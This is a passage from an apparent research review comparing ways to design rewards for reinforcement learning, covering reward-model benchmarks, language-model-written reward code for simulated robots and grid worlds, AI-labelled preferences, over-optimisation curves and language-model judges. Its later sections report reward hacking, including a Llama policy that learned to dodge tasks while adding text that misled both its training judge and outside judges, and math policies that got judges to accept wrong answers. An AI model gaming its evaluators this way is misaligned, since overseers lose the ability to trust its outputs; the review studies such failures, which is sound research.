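A benchmark is useful for choosing a reward if its scores predict how good the resulting answers will be. They do this well for best-of-N sampling, in which a program keeps the highest-scoring of several answers. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks other than RewardBench 2, and used 113 reward models to choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its chosen answers was 0.87. *RM-Bench* reports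 the same tendency for mathematics and code. Both results fit the theory, since best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers.

Reinforcement learning gave a very different result. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 scalar reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after training |
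|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same family, low accuracy, including some trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same family, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different family | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Very inaccurate reward models led to poor policies, but above a score of about 50, higher accuracy no longer helped. In the first group, reward models that differed by 19 points on the benchmark produced policies that differed by only about 1 point. The most accurate reward model produced almost no improvement, although it was the best of the 17 for best-of-N sampling. Without the three inaccurate models, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is about −0.7. The real disadvantage seems to have been that the highest-scoring models happened to come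 from a different family, not that they were more accurate. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training method of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

Malik and colleagues report each policy at its best point during training, which hides any later over-optimisation and may also make some rewards look safer than they are.

Razin and colleagues give a more general reason for the weak link. Benchmark answers usually come from other models, but in training a reward scores only the policy's own answers. A benchmark closer to the intended use might therefore predict training results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, found a rank correlation of 0.37 between its own scores and results after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. All these values are multiples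 of 1/35, as they would be if six reward models were ranked, and with so few models the differences could easily be due to chance.

Lee, Bai and colleagues also trained a policy on each of their rewards. A separate language model judged the hybrid's policy better than the scalar model's in 58.5% of comparisons and better than the untrained policy in 56.9%, which suggests that training on the scalar reward had either no effect or made the answers slightly worse. The hybrid's policy beat the trained judge's policy in 51.5% of comparisons, which is close enough to 50% to be within the margin of error for about 1,000 comparisons. The trained judge had also scored higher than the scalar model on RM-Bench, but lower on the held-out data and PPE Correctness. Accuracy on data like the training set was therefore a poor guide to which reward would train the better policy.

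All 17 reward models in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiment were scalar, so it remains unclear whether an off-the-shelf judge also works worse with a policy from a different family. As with scalar reward models, a judge's high agreement on fixed answers does not guarantee good results in training. The Meta and Yale team whose reasoning judges were described earlier found that judges that agreed closely with a larger model on such answers still produced very different policies.

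## Training experiments in simulated games and robot tasks

In a simulator, researchers can train a separate policy on each reward and compare the results. The simulator records the true outcome, such as how far a drawer is open, and researchers use that outcome to judge each policy. But the methods often differ in how much training, background information and tuning they get, and these differences can affect the results as much as the source of the reward does.

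### The same examples for a judge and a small network

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave the same few examples to GPT-3, used as an off-the-shelf judge, and to a small neural network trained to predict the reward. One of their tasks is the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the policy accepts or rejects the offer on a user's behalf. If it rejects the offer, neither player gets anything. One user might want to reject any offer below 30% of the money, and another any offer below 60%.

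With ten labelled offers, GPT-3 and the network were about equally accurate. With one, only GPT-3 remained accurate, but it also received a short explanation of the label. Without that explanation, its accuracy fell by an average of 32%, so its advantage depended heavily on information that the network could not take as input.

In a harder task, the policy negotiates over books, hats and balls with a partner who values them differently, and the user wants it to negotiate in a particular style. For example, a stubborn policy keeps repeating the same proposal, while a versatile one never repeats a proposal. The prompt contained three sample negotiations with labels and explanations, and GPT-3 judged each new negotiation with a yes or no for whether it matched the style. Kwon and colleagues tested four styles with three seeds (repeated runs with different random numbers).

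| Reward | Correct rewards during training | Policy showed the right style |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 3 examples | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-3, 3 examples with explanations | 90% | 80% |
| True reward | 100% | 84% |

The network needed hundreds more labelled negotiations to match GPT-3's accuracy.

For the versatile style, the network was about as accurate as GPT-3, but only because it answered "no" to 96% of negotiations and "no" was correct for about 70%. Its reward was therefore almost always 0, which barely separated good attempts from bad ones, and the policy trained on it did much worse than the one trained on GPT-3's rewards. This fits Razin and colleagues' theory that a policy learns slowly when its attempts all receive similar scores. Higher accuracy didn't lead to better policies with GPT-2 either. This language model, much smaller than GPT-3, labelled negotiations 24% more accurately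 than the network on average, but its policies did slightly worse.

Kwon and colleagues also tested GPT-3 without any examples, on two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked it which outcomes met a goal, such as equal rewards for both players. The resulting policies chose a suitable outcome 88% of the time, compared with 54% when the prompt left out the goal. When the researchers shuffled the payoffs, GPT-3 became less accurate for most goals. They suspect that its training data included these well-known games. The same could be true of popular robot simulators, whose code and reward functions are often public.

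GPT-3 and the network saw the same examples, but the network started from random weights, so the experiment mainly shows the value of pretraining and explanations. Comparing GPT-3 with a reward model built on a pretrained language model, as in the text benchmarks, would have been more informative. Ten users also tried the method with negotiation styles they chose. They rated the resulting policies 3.72 out of 5 for how well they matched the chosen style, and policies trained for the opposite style 1.56. These ratings show that the policies followed the users' examples, but not that a judge works better than a learned reward model.

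### Forty-nine comparisons against 15,000

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) combines reward code with human preferences. GPT-4 reads a task description and the simulator's code, then writes six reward functions. PPO trains a policy on each one. A person watches videos of the six policies and picks the best and the worst. GPT-4 uses these choices and training statistics to write six new functions. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

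The researchers count 49 comparisons for the method. Each of the five rounds takes 9, with 5 to find the best of six videos and 4 to find the worst of the remaining five. The final choice takes another 4. In most of the experiments, a program made these choices using the true score.

The researchers compared this method with three conventional ones that learn a reward model from comparisons. PrefPPO trains the policy with PPO, PEBBLE is the off-policy method described earlier, and SURF adds the reward model's confident predictions to PEBBLE's labels. Each received 49, 150, 1,500 or 15,000 comparisons.

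The table shows results for five of the nine tasks. "No feedback" means that GPT-4 wrote 30 functions without receiving any results, and the researchers kept the best. The cabinet score is the success rate, the running scores measure forward progress, and the hand scores count how many times in a row a robot hand turned an object to its target position.

| Task | PEBBLE, 49 comparisons | PEBBLE, 15,000 comparisons | GPT-4 code, no feedback | GPT-4 code, 49 comparisons |
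|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ant running | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid running | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.26 | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 |
| Allegro Hand | 0.15 | 0.28 | 23.88 | 25.03 |

Yu and colleagues claim that their method needs at least 30 times fewer human queries. The arithmetic supports this, since 1,500 divided by 49 is about 31, and on these five tasks the conventional methods still did worse with 15,000 comparisons. But GPT-4's code also beat PEBBLE with 15,000 comparisons when GPT-4 received no feedback. Without feedback, the code achieved about 95% of the full method's improvement over PEBBLE on the Allegro Hand, about 70% on the Shadow Hand and the humanoid, and 23% on the Ant. Most of the reduction in queries on the first three tasks therefore came from GPT-4's prior knowledge, the simulator code and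 the chance to choose among 30 trained policies. Preferences contributed the largest share on the Ant.

On the hand tasks, PEBBLE did barely better with 15,000 comparisons than with 49, so a shortage of labels was probably not its main problem. Episodes in these tasks vary in length, and the researchers compared whole episodes instead of the short clips that the original methods use. This may have made it harder for the reward models to learn which actions were good. The researchers also left out part of SURF. But the conventional methods had one advantage, because their labels came from a detailed hand-written reward, while the labels for GPT-4 came from a simpler measure of success.

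The scoring also favours methods with variable results, because each number in the table is the best of five repeated experiments. If results follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For the Ant, this adds about 2.0 points to the new method's score but only 0.65 to PEBBLE's. Comparing averages would therefore reduce the gap from 3.5 points to roughly 2.2. This effect is too small to explain the gaps on the hand tasks.

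Five volunteers made the choices themselves on five of the tasks. On every task, the best score with their choices was higher than the best score without feedback, but the difference on the humanoid (8.39 versus 8.31) was well within the variation between runs. The experiments with volunteers also used GPT-4o, a newer model than the one that wrote code without feedback, so part of any improvement may come from the change of model. No volunteers labelled clips for PEBBLE or the other conventional methods, so the study did not directly measure the saving in human effort.

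Christiano and colleagues measured 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. At that rate, 15,000 comparisons would take 12 to 21 hours, and 49 would take less than five minutes. But a person using the new method has to wait several hours between rounds while the policies train. A full experiment took less than a day on one GPU machine. The new method trained 30 policies for the humanoid, but its total training time was similar to PEBBLE's with 1,500 comparisons.

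Human choices were most useful for making a humanoid jump like a person, a task with no obvious formula. Most reward functions led to a jump that began by lifting one leg, which would have passed a simple test of whether the robot left the ground. A volunteer instead chose a robot that would have failed that test, because it tried to jump with both legs but didn't leave the ground. Later rounds developed this into a two-legged jump. Seventeen of 20 other people preferred it to the best jump that GPT-4's code produced without feedback, though this is only one successful trial.

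### Generated code and experts' formulas

GPT-4 can also write reward functions that compete with those of experienced engineers. The ones it wrote for Eureka beat the engineers' on most of the 29 tasks, though Eureka had selected its reward functions using the same measure of success as the comparison.

Yu and colleagues reran Eureka with six working reward functions per round instead of 16, to match their own method. Eureka received the true score of each policy, while their method was told only which policies were best and worst. The two performed similarly on most tasks. Eureka scored 10.86 on the Ant and 11.53 on the Shadow Hand, compared with 12.04 and 13.23 for their method, and did slightly better than their method on the Allegro Hand. GPT-4 does not seem to need exact scores to improve a reward function, as long as someone can identify the best and worst policies.

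Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4's reward code with experts' rewards on 17 tasks for simulated robot arms, using five seeds. On 13 of them, policies trained on the generated code learned about as well and as fast as those trained on the expert's reward, or better. The generated code was clearly better on four of those 13, including the Meta-World drawer task, where it led to a higher success rate. However, GPT-4's first reward code for a drawer in the other simulator, ManiSkill2, rewarded the robot for keeping the handle still, so success on one version of a task does not guarantee success on another.

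Xie and colleagues tuned the training algorithm's settings for the expert's reward and kept them for the generated code, which made the comparison a stricter test of that code. However, an expert's reward is not the best possible reward, and how well it works depends on the algorithm, as the two sets of Meta-World rewards showed. Beating an expert's reward therefore shows that GPT-4 can do as well as an engineer's attempt under a particular algorithm, but not that its rewards will work well with other algorithms.

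GPT-4 also wrote rewards for six movements that had no expert formula, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. The researchers judged the videos themselves and reported that the backflip policy succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts. Unlike the reward in the earlier backflip experiments, the generated reward needed no human comparisons, but again no common score measures the quality of the backflips.

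Training used no human labels, but an expert first had to describe each environment in code. The form of this description also limits which tasks are possible. An earlier method that combined ready-made reward terms worked on only two of the ManiSkill2 tasks, partly because it couldn't represent the surface of a complicated object such as a chair.

If the first reward fails, a person can help correct it. In a task of stacking one cube on another, comments on videos raised the success rate from 0 to nearly 100% in fewer than three rounds. The researchers gave the comments themselves, without using their knowledge of the code, and each round required a new training run.

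Sun and colleagues' method needs no human comments, and it needs fewer training runs because it first tests revised rewards on stored episodes. It matched or beat the expert's reward on 10 of 12 robot tasks, clearly beating it on three. These results suggest that a broad search like Eureka's is often unnecessary for this kind of task, although Eureka may find better rewards on harder tasks.

### Using a judge to adjust the constants

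A language model can choose sensible terms for a reward but assign them poor weights. One model set the height of a four-legged robot's body to 0.3 metres, and its explanation was that the number was arbitrary and depended on the robot. In *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024) therefore use the model only to choose the terms and rank attempts. A separate algorithm then adjusts the reward's constants until the reward ranks the attempts in the same order as the model.

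Suppose the reward for the drawer is

$$r = \text{opening} - w \times \text{gripper distance}$$

Suppose the reward is the distance the drawer opens minus $w$ times the gripper's distance from the handle. In attempt A, the drawer opens by 0.2 metres but the gripper ends up 0.3 metres from the handle. In attempt B, the gripper stays on the handle and the drawer stays closed. With $w = 1$, A scores −0.1 and B scores 0, so leaving the drawer closed scores higher. If a language model ranks A above B, the reward matches that ranking only when $0.2 - 0.3w > 0$, or $w < 0.67$. The ranking therefore narrows the range of $w$ without requiring a numerical estimate from the model.

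The method can tolerate occasional ranking mistakes because it assumes, as in the Bradley-Terry model, that a better attempt is more likely to rank higher but not certain to. This is useful because the language model consistently misranked attempts whose numbers differed only slightly. Sometimes the policy still fails even though the formula and the language model rank every attempt the same way. The algorithm then prompts the language model for a suggestion to raise or lower a particular constant, and accepts the change only if it creates no new ranking mismatches.

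Zeng and colleagues tested this on nine simulated robot tasks. They report that training was faster and more successful than with the initial rewards, and that the method used far fewer tokens than Eureka's search. The method doesn't need a human for the ranking step, but it still measures the policy's success rate to decide when to stop. It also changes only the constants in the reward formula, so it can't add a missing term.

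### When reward code helps a sparse reward, and when it fails

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* looks at what happens when a language model writes a single reward function without seeing any results. Its main experiments use MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which a policy might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The normal reward comes only at the end. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote additional rewards for intermediate steps, and the researchers trained policies with PPO for 3,000 episodes, using ten seeds.

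The experiments also included random network distillation, which rewards the policy for reaching unfamiliar situations. A fixed network with random weights produces an output for each observation, and a second network learns to predict that output. The prediction error starts large and shrinks as an observation becomes familiar, so it can serve as an exploration bonus that requires no knowledge of the task.

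The table shows success rates over the last 100 episodes. "Revised code" went through up to three rounds of correction before the final training run.

| Task | Sparse reward | Exploration bonus | Hand-written reward | Code, one attempt | Revised code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, small room | 99.8% | 13.2% | 99.9% | 85.3% | 99.7% |
| Key and door, larger room | 2.3% | 0.1% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
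| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 10.4% | 29.2% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 85.5% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 88.8% |
| Four connected rooms | 27.2% | 6.1% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |
| Moving a ball, then unlocking a door | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Additional rewards made the biggest difference in the larger key-and-door room, where a policy rarely reaches the goal by chance. In the small room, the sparse reward was already enough, and the first generated reward made the average result worse. In the four connected rooms, every additional reward, including the one written by an experienced person, did worse than the sparse reward alone.

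This table understates how well the exploration bonus can work. When the researchers reduced its weight by a factor of ten, the policy solved the small room in every run. In the larger room, it still succeeded less than 1% of the time with each of the three weights they tried. The bonus rewards exploration in general, so the policy can't learn from it that the key matters.

Results from a single attempt also varied widely. The average was 58.3%, but the standard deviation was 47 percentage points, so most rewards either worked very well or failed almost completely. To find out why, the researchers trained policies on five reward functions, using the same five seeds for each. In the larger key-and-door room, they attribute an estimated 96% of the variation (95% interval: 66% to 100%) to the reward function and almost none to the seed. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the reward function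 accounted for only about 7% (95% interval: 0% to 63%). Both estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that a new reward function is much more likely to help in the key-and-door room than in Hopper.

For tasks like the key-and-door room, the results of a study that tests only one generated reward would mainly depend on whether that reward happened to be good. Repeating the training run with different seeds wouldn't help much, because every run would use the same reward. Researchers need to generate several rewards and report the results for all of them. A small test with three other language models, including GPT-5.2, suggests that the problem isn't specific to Claude Haiku, but it used only three seeds per model.

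### Recurring faults and a cheap repair

The researchers assigned a main fault to each of 49 reward functions that had gone through revision. In 23 of them, repeated actions earned too much reward, which the paper calls reward flooding. Another 17 reflected a misunderstanding of the environment, such as using the wrong number for an action or reading information that didn't exist. The other nine were rare or unclear cases. These figures cover only rewards that needed revision, so they don't measure how often a language model makes such mistakes in general.

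In one case of reward flooding, the function paid 0.02 points for every step forward. The policy walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Suppose the goal is worth 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, as in these experiments. An endless series of forward steps would be worth up to

$$\frac{0.02}{1 - 0.99} = 2$$

points, which is more than the goal. The bonus for a motionless drawer handle was the same kind of mistake. A payment that is harmless once can become the best source of reward if the policy can collect it forever.

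The repair method first trains a policy for 500 episodes. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the software sends the language model a warning that the policy may be exploiting the reward. If both are below 0.1, the warning is that the reward is probably too weak. The language model then rewrites the reward code. After at most three such rounds, the final policy trains for 3,000 episodes. Each reward takes one to four successful model calls.

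Part of the improvement could have come from extra practice, since three trial runs add 1,500 episodes. To check this, the researchers also trained policies on the original code for 4,500 episodes. These policies succeeded 57.9% of the time in the larger key-and-door room and 54.8% in the corridor, well below the 97.6% and 86.7% for the revised code.

They also removed parts of the feedback to find out which information the language model needed.

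| Feedback to the language model | Key and door, larger room | Key in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a fixed list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus a warning about the suspected fault | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On the corridor task, the fixed list of common mistakes made a large difference. The additional gain from specific warnings could be due to chance on both tasks. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by adding a fixed list to the prompt.

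Generating three independent rewards and keeping the best one after a short trial also worked well, giving 92.3% in the larger room and 60.1% in the corridor. Neither result was statistically significantly different from that of repeated revision. Choosing from several candidates is especially useful when failures are mostly random, but less so when all the candidates contain the same mistake.

The corridor result is less reliable than its average suggests, because one of the ten policies succeeded only 19% of the time. More information about the simulator can also lead to a worse reward. In a separate test with five seeds, the same method averaged 55.2% when the language model's input included text descriptions of events and 86.8% without them. The researchers suggest that some descriptions drew attention to irrelevant objects.

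The warning system can also introduce errors. Tasks such as running have no clear moment of success, so the software recorded a success rate of 0 and warned about reward exploitation in every round. The language model then removed useful parts of the reward. On Hopper, a policy trained with the ordinary reward scored 882 after 1,600 episodes, while one trained with the revised reward code scored 525 after the same total practice. The researchers replaced the success test with one based on changes in the score, which stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve the policies.

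### Reusing one set of hints for several tasks

*Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* protects against reward flooding by turning the language model's advice into a potential function, so the policy can't gain by collecting the same bonus repeatedly.

The method first uses random network distillation to explore the environment without a task. A program turns samples of this experience into text, and the language model generates general advice about which behaviour is useful, such as avoiding walls or finding food. It can generate this advice in three ways.

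- It can write code that scores a state, and revise the code over 20 rounds.
- It can compare pairs of episodes, which then serve as training data for a small neural network.
- It can suggest goals for different situations. During training, a program finds situations similar to the current one and measures how close the policy is to the suggested goals.

None of these versions runs the language model during the final training, but their requirements differ. Code needs structured information about the environment, while the small network can learn from images. The version with suggested goals needs text descriptions throughout training and another model to compare them.

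In MiniGrid and the game Crafter, all three versions substantially reduced the practice needed to learn new tasks. The same advice also helped with tasks not in the original data. A developer can therefore reuse the model calls and initial exploration across many tasks, rather than writing a new reward for each one. For a single task, the initial exploration should count towards the total practice.

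### Where the measure of success comes from

Most of these methods are presented as automating reward design but still rely on a measure of success. Eureka uses one to choose the best reward, and the repair method for MiniGrid uses one to detect faults. Sun and colleagues need one to separate successful from failed episodes, and Zeng and colleagues use one to decide when training is finished. In these cases, the language model mainly turns a sparse reward into one that is easier to learn from.

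Yu and colleagues replace this measure with human choices, which makes their method suitable for tasks such as a natural-looking jump. But people can't judge every task from a video. The researchers left out a task in which a four-legged robot follows changing speed commands, because a viewer couldn't tell whether it was obeying them. A language model could in principle write its own test of success, but a mistake in that test would affect the choice of every later reward, and discovering it would still require independent evaluation.

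### Comparing the costs

The MiniGrid experiment controls best for additional practice, because it gave the original code as many episodes as the revised code. Xie and colleagues compare language-model rewards with experts' formulas most clearly, since they trained policies on both with the same settings. The comparisons with learned reward models are less balanced, because in both cases the language model had knowledge or explanations that the conventional method lacked. Those results show how useful that information is, but not which method learns more from the same information.

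In the table, "practice" refers to training the policy, and "language-model use" includes both judging and writing code.

| Comparison | Human input for the reward | Practice | Language-model use | Was it fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and a small network, Kwon and colleagues | The same 3 labelled negotiations for both, plus explanations for GPT-3 | The same for both | One judgment per negotiation for GPT-3 | Partly. Only GPT-3 had pretraining and explanations |
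| GPT-4 code and PEBBLE, Yu and colleagues | 49 comparisons and up to 15,000, mostly from a program | 30 policies for GPT-4 code; similar training time to PEBBLE with 1,500 comparisons on one task | At least 30 reward functions, but no calls while a policy trains | Partly. GPT-4 had the task description and simulator code |
| Eureka and experts' rewards, Ma and colleagues | No preference labels, but a measure of success | Up to 400 training runs per task for Eureka | 16 functions per round for five rounds, repeated five times | Partly. Eureka selected its rewards with the same measure used for the final comparison |
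| GPT-4 code and experts' rewards, Xie and colleagues | No labels, but an expert's description of the environment | The same settings for both rewards | One reward function, plus corrections if the code crashes | Mostly. The settings favoured the expert's reward |
| Revised and original code, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* | No labels, but a test of success | Up to 4,500 episodes for both in the controlled comparison | One to four calls for revised code, one for the original | Yes for practice, although results in the corridor varied widely |

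## Training experiments on language models

A simulator can record whether a drawer opened, but researchers have no direct measure of whether a summary is good. When they train language models, they therefore use a proxy, such as human raters, a mathematics checker or a larger language model, and their experiments can detect only the failures that the proxy picks up.

### AI labels in place of human labels

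*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model can replace the people who label comparisons. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless answers. For each task, the researchers trained a small language model, PaLM 2 XS, on two reward models of the same size. One reward model learned from people's choices, and the other from the choices of PaLM 2 L, a much larger model that labelled the same pairs of answers. The researchers showed PaLM 2 L every pair in both orders and averaged the two results to reduce its bias towards one position.

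Human raters then judged the trained policies.

| Measure | Starting policy | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting policy's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless answers | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human labels: summaries | – | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model's accuracy on human labels: helpful | – | 76.0% | 67.8% |
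| Reward model's accuracy on human labels: harmless | – | 72.1% | 69.7% |

Raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with AI labels over those from the policy trained with human labels 50% of the time, and its helpful answers 52% of the time, so the two kinds of label worked about equally well. AI labels did better on harmlessness, though a policy that refused every request would score 100% on that measure. The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate on held-out human labels, so this is another case in which benchmark accuracy did not predict the training result.

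Length explains much of the improvement over the starting policy. Both trained policies wrote summaries of just over 160 characters, compared with 132 before training. Correcting for length lowered their win rates from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%. The researchers also chose each final policy from four high-reward candidates, using a language model's verdicts and a dozen examples that they read themselves. Their results therefore exclude any over-optimisation later in training.

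Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, so 100,000 comparisons would cost $6,000 instead of $67,000. The AI estimate is based on GPT-4's 2023 prices, although PaLM 2 did the labelling, and the human estimate excludes the cost of training annotators. Both estimates are out of date, but the gap is large enough that AI labels could still be cheaper even if the estimates were far off.

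Combining human and AI labels did not help. A reward model trained on a simple pool of both produced a policy that beat the starting policy in 71% of comparisons, against 74% with human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a review, describes newer methods that combine many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, and conditions under which training still provably recovers people's preferences.

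A small number of human labels can help by exposing the AI's consistent errors. Suppose an AI labeller picks the longer answer in 65% of pairs and people pick it in 55%. Another million AI labels would only confirm the 65%, while 1,000 human labels would be enough to estimate the human rate to within about 3 percentage points. A method can then correct for the difference, which simply pooling the human and AI labels would not do.

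### Over-optimisation curves

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, and trained a policy using one of these models as the reward. They could then score the policy with the gold model as often as they liked.

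They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point as $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score during reinforcement learning followed a simple formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the policy improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors in the reward model eat into the improvement. Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives the point at which training should stop:

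$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d_{\text{peak}}) = \beta\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, which is 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Beyond that, the policy is worse than before training.

For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at $d = 4.5$ with a gain of 1.8. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ by a quarter, to 0.3, the peak moves to $d = 10.3$ and the gain there rises by more than 70%, to 3.1.

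Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models have this effect. With a policy of 1.2 billion parameters and 90,000 comparisons, they could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of reward model, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. This let them predict the peak gold score for a given size. The peak was not visible in the reward that the policy trained on, which eventually rose roughly in proportion to $d$.

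More labels also helped, but their effect is harder to predict. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the preference dataset but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer could therefore use these curves to choose the size of a reward model, but not to decide whether to buy another 50,000 labels.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits their results well, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the over-optimisation.

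These curves describe a simplified case because the gold model, unlike people, labels consistently. Gao and colleagues also tested only conventional reward models, so their constants don't apply to language-model judges.

### Judges with and without reasoning

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used the same design to test judges. Their gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b. They trained reasoning judges, Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, to copy its scores and reasoning. For comparison, they trained non-reasoning Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to copy only its scores. The researchers trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold-standard judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

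Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge hacked its reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their gold scores first rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and generally led to a higher peak, as larger reward models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. A KL penalty didn't prevent the reward hacking.

Judging by their gold scores alone, policies trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to avoid reward hacking. Their scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

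The answers were useless because the Llama policy had learned to avoid the task and add text that made avoiding it look like the correct response. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the 100 answers they inspected by hand. They rewrote the gold judge's prompt several times to counter it, but the judge still gave these answers high scores.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from another model, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy.

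In this experiment, the gold score didn't show the usual sign of reward hacking, because the policy's answers exploited a weakness that the training judge and the gold judge shared. A language model used as the gold judge can confirm that a policy has hacked its reward, but a rising gold score doesn't prove that the policy is improving, so people still have to read some of the answers.

The table's agreement column shows how closely each judge matched the gold judge on fixed answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

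| Judge | Size | Agreement | Policy's score from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | 14 billion | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Non-reasoning, with a list of criteria from the gold judge | 14 billion | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 4 billion | 85.1 | Never became high |
| Reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning only | 8 billion | 86.0 | Never became high |
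| Reasoning, low effort | 8 billion | 79.9 | Severe hacking |
| Reasoning, medium effort | 8 billion | 86.0 | Better than low effort, below high effort |
| Reasoning, high effort | 4 billion | 85.9 | High, through deceptive answers in the Llama policy |
| Reasoning, high effort | 8 billion | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge is a poor predictor of the training outcome. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than a point, but the gold scores of the policies trained with them moved in different directions. Training with the judge that had the highest agreement still led to ordinary reward hacking.

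The difference came from copying the gold judge's reasoning. A judge may learn finer distinctions from full reasoning than from a score alone. It may also pick up more of the gold judge's weaknesses, in which case an answer that it wrongly scores highly is likely to get a high gold score too. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every gold score comes from the model whose reasoning the judges copied.

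With pairwise judges, the non-reasoning judge also led to severe reward hacking, and the policy trained with the reasoning judge again did well by misleading its evaluators. This policy scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard-V2's difficult prompts, almost the same as o3. An off-the-shelf Qwen3 reasoning judge that had not been trained on the gold judge's scores produced very little improvement.

These results apply only loosely to conventional reward models. Like those models, a non-reasoning judge scores an answer without explanation, but Liu and colleagues trained their judges to predict a digit from 0 to 9 as text, without the Bradley-Terry loss or an output layer that gives a single number. A conventional model trained on the same answers might fail sooner, later or in a different way.

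### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Mathematics problems have known answers, so researchers can check solutions without relying on a language model. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, to test what happens when an off-the-shelf judge assesses solutions without seeing the right answer. The reward was based on the judge's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

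The experiment paired two policies (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 12 pairings. Training lasted 150 to 250 steps, without a KL penalty. Wang recorded how often the judge accepted the policy's answers to held-out problems in 11 of the pairings, and the rate rose during training in all 11. But average accuracy on those problems rose by at most 0.04 in any of the 12 pairings, and in several it collapsed.

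The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of the held-out problems before training. AUC is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
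|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
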